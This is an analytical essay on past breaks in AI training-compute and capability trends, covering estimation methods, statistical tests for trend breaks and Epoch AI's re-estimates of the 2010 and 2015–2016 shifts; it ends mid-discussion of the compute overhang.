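# Past breaks in AI compute and progress trends, and what they imply for extrapolating from reasoning models

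## What a break in a trend is, and how compute and capability are measured

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence by measuring, over time, how much computation goes into training models and how well those models do on tests. Training computation began to grow faster around 2010, and a group of far larger systems appeared in 2015–2016. Test scores began to climb faster in 2024, around the time the first reasoning models arrived. These are language models trained, largely by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that succeed), to write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer.

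A forecaster in late 2026 therefore has to choose which trend to extrapolate. The highest score on the capability index of the research institute Epoch AI has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 a year for non-reasoning models. Over two years, those rates produce a gap of 16 points, close to the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 (130) and GPT-5 of August 2025 (150). *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the same choice for the length of task that models can complete. That length could keep doubling every 3.5 months, as in the newer data, or double every 7 months, as in the older data, or its growth could slow from the faster rate to the older one by the end of 2026. While growth is still fast, a forecaster can't tell the first possibility from the third.

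How much the earlier breaks help with this choice depends on what it was that broke, and on how analysts decided that anything had.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a model's final training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It excludes trial runs and discarded experiments, because developers seldom report them. It also excludes the computation a finished model uses to answer questions. The second exclusion matters more than it once did, because developers have scaled up that computation along with reasoning.

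Some developers publish the figure. For the rest, analysts can count operations or work back from the hardware. Counting starts from what happens to each piece of training data: a forward pass through the network produces a prediction, and a backward pass works out how to adjust the network. As Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, a forward pass takes about two operations per connection, and the backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one. For a language model that reads text in units called tokens, this gives a simple rule:

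training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens × passes over the data

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, the training time, the chip's peak speed and the utilization rate, which is the share of peak speed that the run achieved. Epoch AI's *Estimation* applies this method to ImageGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model. OpenAI reported about 2,500 days of work on a V100 chip, which can do 125 trillion operations a second. At an assumed utilization of 30%, the total is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

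Utilization is the least certain input, so Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can. DeepSeek-V3's developer published enough information to use both methods. The model uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives a count of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In the notes to *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI uses the reported chip-hours to calculate a utilization of about 22%. An analyst who had only the chip-hours and assumed the usual 30–50% would have overestimated the compute by about a third at 30%, and arrived at more than twice the counted amount at 50%.

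Epoch AI grades its compute estimates by how precise they are likely to be. The best should be within a factor of 3 of the true value in either direction, and the most speculative, including GPT-4's, within a factor of about 31. Errors of this size barely affect a trend over a decade in which compute grew by many orders of magnitude, but they can distort a trend over a year or two. Compute that grows fourfold a year triples in nine or ten months, so even one of the best estimates can be off by that much growth in either direction.

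### Log scales and doubling times

Analysts plot training compute on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Steady percentage growth then appears as a straight line whose slope gives the growth rate. Analysts state this rate as a doubling time or a yearly factor. A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) a year.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
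|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 1.5x | 8x |
| 10 months | 2.3x | 64x |
| 6 months | 4x | about 1,000x |
| 3.4 months | 11.5x | about 200,000x |

All four doubling times in the table appear in Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), for different periods and samples. Small differences between short doubling times affect annual growth far more than larger differences between long ones. Shortening a long doubling time by ten months adds little to a year's growth, while going from 6 months to 3.4 nearly triples it.

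### Capability

Capability has no natural unit. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures it in human working time. A model's time horizon is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. In the data that Epoch AI reproduces, GPT-4 has a time horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has a time horizon of 289 minutes, with an interval of 109 to 1,225 minutes.

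The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number per model. It rests on a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the capability of the model, D the difficulty of the benchmark, α a number for how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Fitting all the scores at once puts models on the same scale even when they never sat the same test, provided that enough other models link the tests together.

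The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so the scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Scores also shift slightly when new results are added. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in one fit and 153.1 in a later one. Unlike compute, the index can be used without taking a logarithm. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores track the logarithm of the time horizon well (R² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit), so each equal gain in index points corresponds to multiplying task length by roughly the same factor.

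Pretraining loss is a narrower measure. It tracks how badly a model predicts text after its first training stage, before any reinforcement learning, so a lower loss is better.

### Kinds of break

A trend break is a date after which a new line fits a series better than the old one. In a slope change, the growth rate changes, so the gap between the old line and the new one widens every year. In a level shift, the series jumps or drops once and may then continue at its old rate, in which case the gap stays the same.

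Sometimes a new branch forms, meaning that a separate group of models appears well above an existing trend while the old trend continues unchanged. A jump then appears in a plot of only the record-holders but not in a plot of the remaining models. Deciding which models belong to the branch is partly a matter of judgement. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, picked out their unusually large systems by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced the selection.

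An outlier can change a fitted trend even if no similar systems follow it. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimated that frontier training compute had recently grown 3.3x a year with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems, in the data, and 4.2x a year without them.

The important distinction for extrapolation is between a slope change and a level shift, which are easy to confuse when fitting a straight line. For example, a hypothetical index that rises by 5 points every year, with one extra jump of 10 points between years 2 and 3, has a level shift but no slope change.

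| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 100 | 105 | 120 | 125 |

The best-fit straight line through these points rises by 9 points a year. Extended to year 6, it gives 144, whereas the index, still growing at 5 a year, reaches 135. Starting the fit in year 2, just before the jump, raises the slope to 10. Starting it in year 3 gives the correct slope of 5, but two points are too few to trust. More data on both sides of the jump reduce the error but don't remove it. With four years before the jump and four after, the slope is still 6.9.

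Even a fit that allows for a break can miss a jump. The one in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* forces its two lines to meet at the break date, so it can represent a jump only as extra slope. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) instead tries two independent lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, which allows for both a jump and a change in slope.

The split between reasoning and non-reasoning models is also imprecise. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more computation spent on answering, and models that write out their reasoning all arrived within the same few months. In its later analysis of the index, Epoch AI counts every model up to GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as non-reasoning, apart from seven named exceptions, and every model after it as reasoning. The two groups therefore overlap for about half a year. After that, the non-reasoning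 group has no new data, so the label reflects a model's release date as much as its technique.

### One line or two

Two lines always fit the data at least as well as one, because the second can continue the first. A second line is therefore justified only if it improves the fit enough to warrant the extra parameters.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a curve's misfit to the data and a penalty for each adjustable number in the curve, and a lower total is better. The penalty per adjustable number is the natural logarithm of the number of data points, which is about 2.8 for the 17 record-setting models Epoch AI used. A single line has two adjustable numbers, and the broken line has four because it adds a second slope and the date of the break. The break improved the fit by about 9 and added nearly 6 in penalties, giving the broken line a BIC of 47.0 against 50.4 for the single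 line. Epoch AI converts that difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7, which would move even odds to between five and six to one in favour of the break. This is decent support for a break over a single straight line, but the comparison did not include a smoothly accelerating curve.

Cross-validation hides some of the data, fits the curve to the rest and scores its predictions of the hidden part. *Training compute of frontier AI models* used ten-fold cross-validation, which predicts each tenth of the data from the other nine tenths. This is easier than forecasting because the fit usually includes models from both before and after the hidden ones. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* used a test closer to forecasting. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to some date, predicted the following months, then added one more observation and repeated, judging the curves mainly by their error at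 six months. It compared eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. The drawback of this method is that the earliest fits rest on four or five points.

A bootstrap measures how much a result depends on the particular models in the sample. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with some models repeated and others left out, and refits the curve. Repeating this hundreds or thousands of times gives a range of results, which serves as an uncertainty interval. Sevilla and colleagues also multiplied each compute estimate by a random factor between one half and two to allow for measurement error. In Epoch AI's 2,000 resamples of the capability data, the broken line had the better BIC about 80% of the time. The 90% interval for the date of the break ran from March 2023 to August 2024, ending just before the first reasoning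 models came out in September 2024.

None of these tools can determine which models belong in the series. Epoch AI calls a model notable if it has more than 1,000 citations, a state-of-the-art result, historical importance or wide use. In its compute studies, frontier models are those among the ten largest by training compute when released. In capability studies, the term generally refers to models that set a record on release. Epoch AI used the same database to test notable and frontier models for a change of slope in compute up to May 2024. Allowing a change made the BIC 6 points worse for notable models and 38 points better for frontier models.

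Recent breaks warrant extra caution. Ho and colleagues generated artificial benchmark data, so they knew whether progress had accelerated, and flagged an acceleration whenever the fitted slope rose by more than a set ratio. With moderate noise and all models speeding up, this method detected a true doubling of pace within two or three months. It also flagged an acceleration in 38% of the series that contained none.

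### Inputs and outputs

Training compute is an input, something developers pay for. Capability is an output. The best-documented earlier breaks are in the input and the recent one is in the output, and the two need not break together. Ho and colleagues connect them with the equation

C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is the capability gained from a given multiplication of compute, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. On their original scale, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, they put k at about 0.17 and found b rising by about 0.30 a year. Training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly 5x a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's count, which adds another 0.27. The sum is close to the 0.55 a year that Ho and colleagues measured, as it more or less has to be, since b is whatever compute leaves unexplained.

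Suppose capability growth then doubles, to 1.1 a year. On these numbers, compute alone could cause the change only if it grew more than a hundredfold a year. The estimates of k are rough, from 0.12 to 0.20 depending on the family of models, but even with the most favourable estimate, compute would have to grow more than sixtyfold a year. Algorithms could cause the same sharp break in capability with no change in the compute trend, if b rose nearly three times as fast.

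Comparing compute with capability also requires independent estimates of each. Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores for some secretive developers, and it advises leaving those figures out of any study of how scores depend on compute.

The limits on an input are also easier to name. Epoch AI lists data, willingness to invest, electrical power and chip production as possible obstacles to further compute growth. An input can grow faster than such limits would otherwise allow if there is a compute overhang, a stock of affordable computation that nobody has yet used for the purpose. This unusually fast growth lasts until developers have used up the stock.

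## The shifts of about 2010 and 2015–2016 in the historical record of training compute

Sevilla and colleagues proposed the usual division of the compute record into three eras, with boundaries at about 2010 and in late 2015. The evidence for the 2010 boundary is much stronger, because almost any reasonable treatment of the data shows a change of pace around that year. The 2015–2016 boundary depends heavily on how an analyst groups the systems and how much weight they give a few Go-playing programs.

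### The 2022 dataset

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 systems from 1952 to early 2022, which they call milestones. Each system had to learn from data, come with experimental results, advance the state of the art and, much like notable models, pass at least one test of importance, such as a citation count. If several papers described the same system, they kept the most influential one. They chose papers from 2020 onwards by judgement because these had had little time to gather citations. Those choices can affect the later trends, since points at the end of a series strongly influence the slope of a line fitted to it.

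Many papers did not report their training compute. Sevilla and colleagues often had to guess the graphics processor (GPU) from the year of publication, and they often assumed that it ran at 10% of its peak speed. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 post that covers some of the same systems, usually assumes 33% for GPUs. Switching between those two figures changes an estimate more than threefold. The choice has little effect on the estimated growth rate if analysts use the same figure throughout the period, because the estimates then all change by the same factor.

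Sevilla and colleagues next removed systems with unusually little compute. For each system, they calculated a Z-score, the number of standard deviations between the logarithm of its compute and the average for systems that appeared within a year and a half of it. They removed the five systems that were more than two standard deviations below the average. Such systems often came from new fields such as poker, the card game Hanabi and hide-and-seek. The researchers did not filter out systems with unusually high compute, because the largest systems were of most interest. They then fitted each trend as a straight line through the remaining points on a log scale and calculated its 95% interval from 1,000 bootstrap resamples with the factor-of-two noise described earlier.

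### The change of pace around 2010

Training compute doubled every 21.3 months across the 19 systems from before 2010 (interval about 16 to 31 months) and every 5.6 months across the 98 systems from 2010 onwards (interval 5.0 to 6.2 months). Annual growth rose from about 1.5x to 4.4x. Twelve more years at the old pace would have multiplied training compute by about 100. The fitted line for 2010 to 2022 instead rises by a factor of about 60 million, from 10¹⁵ to 6 × 10²² FLOP.

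Nineteen systems in 58 years is a small sample, roughly one every three years. Even so, the fastest earlier growth rate within the interval is less than half the slowest later one. A few missing or badly estimated systems could not create a difference that large.

OpenAI had reached a similar result in 2019, in an addendum to its post. It added older systems, starting with the perceptron, an early neural network that it dates to 1959, and found that training compute doubled about every two years until 2012. It aimed for these older estimates to be accurate only to the nearest order of magnitude, compared with a factor of two or three for the newer ones. But compute rose by about eight orders of magnitude over the period, so a tenfold error at one end would change the doubling time by only about an eighth.

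OpenAI also remarked that the booms and busts in AI investment are barely visible in the series. This finding is weak because a slump of a few years could easily fall between two data points. Sevilla and colleagues count ten older papers added by the addendum, or about one for every five years.

The date of the change is less certain than the change itself. Sevilla and colleagues saw no jump in the data around 2010, and starting the new era in 2012 instead barely changes their results. It moves only the seven systems from 2010 and 2011 into the older group, and the doubling times become 19.6 months before 2012 and 5.7 months from then on.

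The choice of break date affects how well the two trend lines join. With a break in 2010, the old line ends at 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP and the new one begins at 10¹⁵. With a break in 2012, the old line ends at 3 × 10¹⁵ and the new one begins at 10¹⁷, about 30 times higher. Dating the deep learning era from 2012 therefore makes the change look more abrupt, because it adds a level shift to the change in slope. But individual systems scatter widely around both lines, so the gap between them isn't good evidence of a jump.

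The year 2012 is a popular starting date because of AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest that September. Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010 because the features that made AlexNet famous had all appeared earlier. Researchers had argued for training on GPUs by 2005 and had trained image-recognition networks on them by 2006, and in 2009 one group used them for a network with 100 million parameters. A 2010 network for reading handwritten digits had up to nine hidden layers, while AlexNet had eight. Neural networks had also clearly beaten earlier results on handwritten digits, on traffic signs and on a language task based on the Wall Street Journal.

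The best evidence Sevilla's group gives on timing comes from speech recognition. At a workshop in 2009, Li Deng, Dong Yu and Geoffrey Hinton suggested that the field would need deep networks to get past its obstacles. In 2012, four leading speech laboratories jointly published the view that such networks would bring major advances. Sevilla's group concludes that opinion in the field had shifted before AlexNet's win.

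The two accounts differ on when GPUs became common in machine learning. OpenAI describes their use before 2012 as uncommon, whereas Sevilla and colleagues consider it common by 2010 for large models. Both could be right, since the few groups that train large networks may adopt a method years before most researchers do. In that case, the shift to GPUs has no single start date. Growth in training compute may even have sped up gradually, a possibility Epoch AI raised in 2024 when it compared the periods before and after 2010.

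### Why compute grew faster after 2010

Until 2010, training compute per system grew about as fast as chips improved. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors that fit on a chip of a given size doubles roughly every two years. A laboratory could therefore have roughly matched the recorded growth while spending the same amount on each new system.

Better hardware accounts for only a small part of the growth in training compute after 2010. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) combines compute estimates for 124 systems with GPU prices. The computing power that a dollar bought grew by about 1.3x a year, while spending on the final training run grew by about 3.2x a year. On a log scale, spending therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the growth in compute. The fitted cost of a typical milestone system rose from 2 cents in 2009 to $80,000 in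 2022, where cost is the hardware's price multiplied by the fraction of its two-year working life that the run used.

Runs that cost a few cents left a lot of room to spend more. Epoch AI later suggested that there was a compute overhang from 2010 to 2018, which developers began to use once they realized that deep learning improved with size. It said it was not confident in this explanation, which it offered mainly to account for slower growth at the frontier after 2018.

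AlexNet trained for five or six days on two GPUs. Most of the 2012 to 2014 results in OpenAI's collection used one to eight GPUs, because few laboratories could train on more. The large results from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100 GPUs, each about five times as fast as the earlier ones. The standard method then was to give each GPU its own share of the training data, so adding more GPUs brought diminishing returns and eventually stopped helping.

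In 2019 OpenAI cautiously attributed the change of pace to some combination of how much compute a project was able to use and how much its backers were willing to spend. The cost figures are evidence that spending mattered, but they don't separate its effect from that of technical limits, since there is little reason to pay for chips that a training method can't use.

### The large-scale systems from late 2015

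AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, appeared in late 2015. Sevilla and colleagues treat it as the first of a new group of large-scale systems, which large companies trained with compute far above the main trend. They call the remaining systems regular-scale. Their fits for the years around the split are as follows.

| Period and group | Systems | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
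| 2010–2016, all | 20 | 5.3 | 3.9–8.5 |
| 2016–2022, regular-scale | 60 | 5.9 | 4.4–7.9 |
| 2016–2022, large-scale | 19 | 10.7 | 7.9–25.6 |
| 2016–2022, all | 79 | 6.7 | 4.9–10.0 |

The trend for regular-scale systems barely changed at the 2015–2016 shift. The line for 2010–2016 ends at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the line for later regular-scale systems starts at the same value with nearly the same slope. Sevilla and colleagues treat this continuity as evidence that the large-scale systems form a separate trend.

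The argument is weaker than it looks because the analysis excludes the largest systems from the later period but not from the earlier one. With all systems included, training compute after 2016 doubles every 6.7 months, and the interval around that figure comfortably includes the pre-2016 doubling time of 5.3 months. These numbers are also compatible with a single trend that slowed a little or not at all.

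The Z-score that reproduced the selection by eye was 0.76. A system counts as large-scale if the logarithm of its compute is at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems from within two years of it. In a later version of the paper, Sevilla and colleagues tried lower thresholds. At 0.76 the group has 20 systems and a doubling time of 10.3 months. At 0.6 it has 26 systems and 10.7 months, and at 0.54 it has 32 systems and 11.6 months. Regular-scale systems double every 6.0 months at the two higher thresholds and every 6.7 months at the lowest. (The paper gives the size of the large-scale group as 16, 19 or 20, depending on the fit, with doubling times of 9.9 to 10.7 months.)

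These checks show that the slope doesn't depend much on the threshold, but not that there are two groups. In a single bell-shaped distribution, about 22% of points lie more than 0.76 standard deviations above the average. The large-scale group makes up 24% of the systems after 2016 (19 of 79). The same threshold would therefore select a group of about that size, with much more compute than the rest, even if the data contained no separate branch.

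The branch doesn't seem clearly separate from everything else. Sevilla and colleagues name 13 systems that could reasonably go on either side, which is a lot for a group of about 20. These include the image generator DALL-E and OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. They also used the threshold only for the later years, so we can't tell from their results what it would have picked out in, say, 2012.

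Another difficulty is that the first members of the group come from games, where Sevilla and colleagues found no consistent trend. In separate fits for 2009 to 2022, compute doubles every 6.0 months for vision systems and every 4.8 months for language systems. The estimate for games is 4.5 months, but the interval runs from −4.1 to 35.5. A negative doubling time means that compute shrank over time in some of the resamples. This makes it hard to say what trend AlphaGo departed from within its own field.

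### Record-setting systems

One can look for the 2015–2016 shift without Z-scores by keeping only the systems that used more compute than every earlier system. Sevilla and colleagues found seven of these between 2009 and 2016, with a doubling time of 7.2 months. Around September 2015, the series jumps more than 1,000-fold, from 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at the end of the earlier line to 4 × 10²¹ at the start of the later one.

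The growth rate after the jump depends on whether two systems from 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, are included. With them, compute doubles every 8.5 months (interval 2.3 to 19.3) according to the table, though the accompanying text gives a figure of about a year. Without them, it doubles every 7.5 months, and the R² of the fit rises from 0.66 to 0.93. The number of record-setting systems also rises from seven to nine, because four later systems that fell short of the Go programs' record now count.

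Even without the two programs, the later line starts at 10²¹ FLOP, about 300 times higher than where the earlier one ends. Judged by records, the 2015–2016 break was therefore a level shift with little or no change in slope. This is the best evidence that something unusual happened, though Sevilla and colleagues advise against relying on it. Records tend to reflect a few expensive projects more than the general growth of the field, and each of these lines is based on only seven or nine points.

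### Bigger budgets or better ways to use chips

Sevilla and colleagues argue that the large-scale systems appeared mainly because companies were willing, from 2016, to spend far more on a few flagship projects than earlier trends suggested. They cite rough costs of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II, and $4.6 million for the language model GPT-3. The two game-playing systems drew a lot of publicity, which may have justified the expense, and OpenAI could recover some of its costs by selling access to GPT-3.

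The $35 million figure comes not from DeepMind but from *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), a blog post that estimates what an outsider would pay to repeat the project on rented chips. DeepMind had reported 4.9 million games of self-play in 72 hours, at about 0.4 seconds a move, on machines with four of Google's TPU chips each. At an average of 211 moves a game, this would take about 1,600 machines. Chips rented for $6.50 an hour each, so the games would cost about $3 million. DeepMind's longer run produced 29 million games over 40 days with a network twice as deep, which raises the estimate to about $35 million. DeepMind presumably paid less, because it had the same parent company as Google and the rental price probably included a sizeable profit margin.

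Epoch AI estimated that the same system cost $1.5 million, less than a twentieth as much. That still puts AlphaGo Zero about 5,000 times above the trend for its date. No system cost more until the language models Megatron-Turing NLG and PaLM, about four years later. PaLM, at $3.2 million, was only about 50 times above the trend.

None of this can confirm the funding explanation, though, because Epoch AI converted compute into dollars at a rate that depends only on the publication date. Any system far above the compute trend will therefore also be far above the cost trend, whatever its developer paid. Independent evidence would have to come from budgets or purchase records, and it is especially hard to find for AlphaGo Zero because Google has never sold its TPUs. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) had to estimate the cost of a TPU from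 manufacturing costs and the prices of similar GPUs. They consider the resulting training costs accurate to within a factor of about five.

A second method in the 2023 cost study uses the prices of the GPUs that developers trained on. It excludes everything trained on TPUs, including AlphaGo, but Google's neural translation system from 2016 is still an outlier. Its estimated cost of $300,000 is more than 1,000 times the trend, which suggests that the jump wasn't limited to Go. But estimates for that system are uncertain, because OpenAI multiplied the reported hardware time by about 32, the midpoint on a log scale between 10 and 100, to allow for the production version's much larger dataset.

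OpenAI's more technical explanation for 2016 and 2017 is that new methods allowed far more chips to work at once. One was to process huge batches of training data together. Another was architecture search, in which a program tries many network designs. A third was expert iteration, the approach behind AlphaGo Zero, in which a program learns from the results of its own search for good moves. Specialized hardware such as TPUs also helped, as did faster connections between chips.

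One of the architecture searches trained 12,800 networks on 800 GPUs over 28 days. These networks hardly depend on one another, so the work is easy to split across many machines. The same is true of self-play games, which let DeepMind use well over a thousand machines at once. According to Epoch AI, most of the training compute for AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero went into simulating games to generate data.

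Budgets and methods probably both mattered. A company could not spend much more on a training run until it had a way to use the extra chips, and the new methods could not lead to larger runs unless someone paid for those chips. The relative importance of the two affects whether the large-scale systems should be grouped together. If the Go programs were so large because their work was easy to divide among chips, they have little in common with the language models that set the later records, and a trend line through both would combine two different developments.

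### Why the large-scale line looks slower

Training compute doubles about every ten months in the large-scale trend, compared with six in the main trend. Sevilla and colleagues say the difference could be noise, and they offer four other possible reasons.

The global chip shortage of 2020–2022 raised GPU prices in Germany and Austria to as much as three times the list price. It may have delayed some training runs, but it came too late to explain slow growth before 2020.

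Engineering is a more plausible obstacle for the whole period. Splitting a very large model across many chips takes a dedicated team, and a mistake can be too expensive to correct. After training GPT-3, OpenAI discovered that a bug had left some test material in the training data, but it could not afford to retrain the model.

Budgets also have limits. Google's T5 language project may have cost $10 million in cloud computing, and OpenAI had $500 million of computing credits from Microsoft. If a project's cost doubled every six months, it would rise from $10 million to $500 million in under three years.

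The remaining possibility is that companies kept their largest models to themselves. Nobody can check this from published papers.

The way the systems were chosen is a fifth explanation, and later work has made it more convincing than the other four. Epoch AI argued in 2023 that the large-scale selection gives extra weight to outliers, and that the earliest outliers were so extreme that later ones look modest. Cottier and colleagues then compared several ways of choosing frontier models for their study of costs. Most gave similar growth rates. The exception was choosing models by their distance from the trend, as the 0.76 threshold does. This method imposes "an artificially flat floor" and leaves out many of the earlier models.

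The rule could flatten a trend because it sets the threshold too high at the start of the period and too low at the end. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero raise the average and spread of compute around 2017, so other systems from those years need more compute to qualify. A system from early 2022 has no later neighbours in the data, so the average it has to exceed comes almost entirely from older and smaller systems.

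The cost estimates differ as expected from this. For large-scale systems, the 2023 study estimated cost growth at about 1.6x a year. Cottier and colleagues, who chose the ten largest models at each date, found 2.4x a year from 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. The choice of models may not explain all of the difference, because they also had newer data and a more detailed cost model. Epoch AI dropped the 0.76 rule in its 2024 compute study, partly because it was sensitive to outliers.

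The two trend lines from 2022 could not both have continued for long. The large-scale line was more than 1,000 times above the regular-scale line in 2016 but only about 30 times above it in 2022. If both had kept their slopes, ordinary milestone systems would have caught up with the exceptionally large ones by about 2027. Epoch AI made the same point about costs.

### What a fit made in hindsight can settle

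The intervals in these studies understate the real uncertainty. The bootstrap treats the groups and the dates separating them as fixed, but Sevilla and colleagues chose both after looking at the data.

The exact placement of the 2010 boundary matters little, because the old and new doubling times differ by a factor of nearly four and moving the boundary by two years hardly changes either. The sample is also biased towards English-language academic papers and towards systems that later seemed important, but such a bias could explain the change in slope only if it had itself changed sharply around 2010. The record therefore supports a change in slope, though it can't establish the exact year or rule out a gradual acceleration.

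The 2015–2016 shift is much more open to doubt, because it depends mostly on how the systems are grouped. Compute for the large-scale systems also grew unevenly. It doubled every 3.0 months from AlphaGo to AlphaZero, which DeepMind published in December 2017, and every 8.7 months from then until early 2022. The ten-month doubling time comes from a single line through both periods, and it reflects the high compute of the first few systems at least as much as any regular growth after them.

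Sevilla and colleagues also considered a single trend, with a doubling time that lengthened from about four months to about five after 2017. They preferred two trends, partly because of the funding explanation and partly because two trends better fit the stall that Alex Lyzhov had found in the growth of the largest systems after 2017. But they already had the data up to 2022 when they drew the distinction, and fitting those years is a much easier test than predicting them.

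In their summary of "Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning", Sevilla and colleagues list the three eras among the paper's more speculative contributions. The paper also says that they are not confident in the distinction between large-scale and regular-scale systems. Later researchers have still used the start of the large-scale era as a boundary. Cottier and colleagues begin their sample on 1 October 2015 because they take that date as the start of the era.

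The record does support the narrower claim that, in 2015–2016, the largest training runs moved at least two orders of magnitude above the trend set by earlier records. In 2022 it was still unclear whether they had also begun a trend with its own growth rate, because there were only seven years of data and the most extreme systems came near the beginning.

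## Whether the new compute trends held: re-estimates with more data

By May 2024, Epoch AI had compute estimates for 333 notable models released since 2010, compared with the 98 that Sevilla and colleagues used in 2022. The extra data hardly changed the overall trend since about 2010, but the trend for the largest models changed considerably, partly because Epoch AI redefined the frontier and partly because growth there seems to have slowed around 2018.

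### The overall trend after 2010

In *Training compute of frontier AI models*, Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1x a year from 2010 to May 2024 (90% interval 3.7x to 4.6x). The 2022 estimate was 4.4x a year. Compounded over a decade, the two rates differ by only a factor of two.

The two datasets cover mostly the same years, so their estimates were bound to agree to some extent. A stricter test uses only models released after February 2022, when the first analysis ended. Their compute also grew 4.4x a year, but the interval runs from 1.5x to 11.8x. Two years of new models showed that the growth rate had not changed dramatically, but didn't provide enough data to measure the new rate precisely.

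Epoch AI also checked whether a more complicated curve would describe the whole period better than a single exponential. It tried a change of slope, a jump followed by a new slope, and a hyperbola. The single exponential had the lowest BIC, at 1,351.9, followed by the hyperbola at 1,354.5, the change of slope at 1,358.1 and the jump at 1,361.3. In cross-validation the four curves were almost equally accurate, with the hyperbola very slightly ahead.

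This is weak evidence against a break. The change of slope beat the single exponential in 42% of the bootstrap resamples, and the jump did so in 46%. The best estimate for the date of a change of slope was December 2018, but the interval ran from 2013 to 2023, most of the period. Epoch AI concluded that it could not rule out an acceleration. A moderate change would be hard to see because individual models scatter so widely. The cross-validation error implies that a typical model lies a factor of about 60 above or below the line.

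Still, an analyst who extended the post-2010 trend in 2022 would have had no reason to abandon it in 2024. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* later put the compute growth rate for notable models since 2010 at 4.4x again.

### The slowdown at the frontier

For the largest models, Epoch AI replaced the 0.76 threshold with its top-ten rule. On the same data for 2010 to May 2024, the old rule gives growth of 3.7x a year and the new one gives 5.3x (4.9x to 5.7x). Every cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20 gives between 5.2x and 5.4x, so the choice of ten matters little. Much of the apparent slowness of large models in the 2022 analysis therefore came from the rule used to select them.

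Some slowdown remains under the new definition. A single exponential fits the frontier poorly, and a curve with a break has a much lower BIC. The shape of the break depends on whether the data include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero and whether the fit allows a jump.

| Data and curve | BIC | Cross-validation error | Recent growth per year (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the Go programs, single exponential | 239.3 | 0.74 | 5.3x (4.9–5.7) |
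| With the Go programs, change of slope | 201.4 | 0.63 | 3.3x (2.8–4.1) |
| With the Go programs, jump and new slope | 195.1 | 0.60 | 4.4x (3.7–5.3) |
| Without them, single exponential | 222.4 | 0.53 | 5.3x (4.9–5.7) |
| Without them, change of slope | 201.5 | 0.51 | 4.2x (3.6–4.9) |
| Without them, jump and new slope | 203.2 | 0.54 | 4.8x (3.8–6.0) |

Epoch AI prefers the fit without the Go programs and without a jump, in which growth slows to 4.2x a year around the start of 2018 (interval October 2016 to August 2019). Epoch AI left the two programs out because they are unusual examples of modern machine learning and because the huge amount of compute they used just before the break distorts the trend. Including them pulls up the end of the first line, and the second line has to start from that raised point, so it comes out too flat.

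The 3.3x figure therefore deserves little weight. When the data include the Go programs, the curve that allows a jump has the lowest BIC and gives recent growth of 4.4x. Most of the gap between 3.3x and 4.2x comes from forcing two lines to meet at a pair of outliers.

The evidence for a slowdown is also weaker than the BIC figures suggest. Without the Go programs, a fit that allows a change of slope improves the BIC by 21 points and beats the single exponential in every resample, but it only reduces the cross-validation error from 0.53 to 0.51. If the fit also allows a jump, the error rises slightly, and the interval for recent growth includes the 5.3x average for the whole period. There is good evidence that one exponential doesn't fit the frontier, but weaker evidence that the frontier's growth rate fell by any particular amount. Epoch AI summarizes recent frontier growth as about 4x a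 year but says it is not confident in this interpretation.

A 2023 analysis by Lohn, which Epoch AI cites, also found slower growth after about 2017. Lohn kept only models close to the existing compute record, a method more sensitive to outliers. The analysis also used Epoch AI's data, so its result is not independent confirmation.

### The overhang explanation

Epoch AI suggests that growth slowed because the compute overhang of 2010 to 2018 ran out. While it lasted, developers could scale up quickly on small but fast-growing clusters of GPUs. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to obtain.

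100 V100 chips running at 30% of peak speed would take about a month to reach that threshold of 10²² operations. A well-funded laboratory could assemble that many chips without building a special facility, but ten or a hundred times as many might require one.

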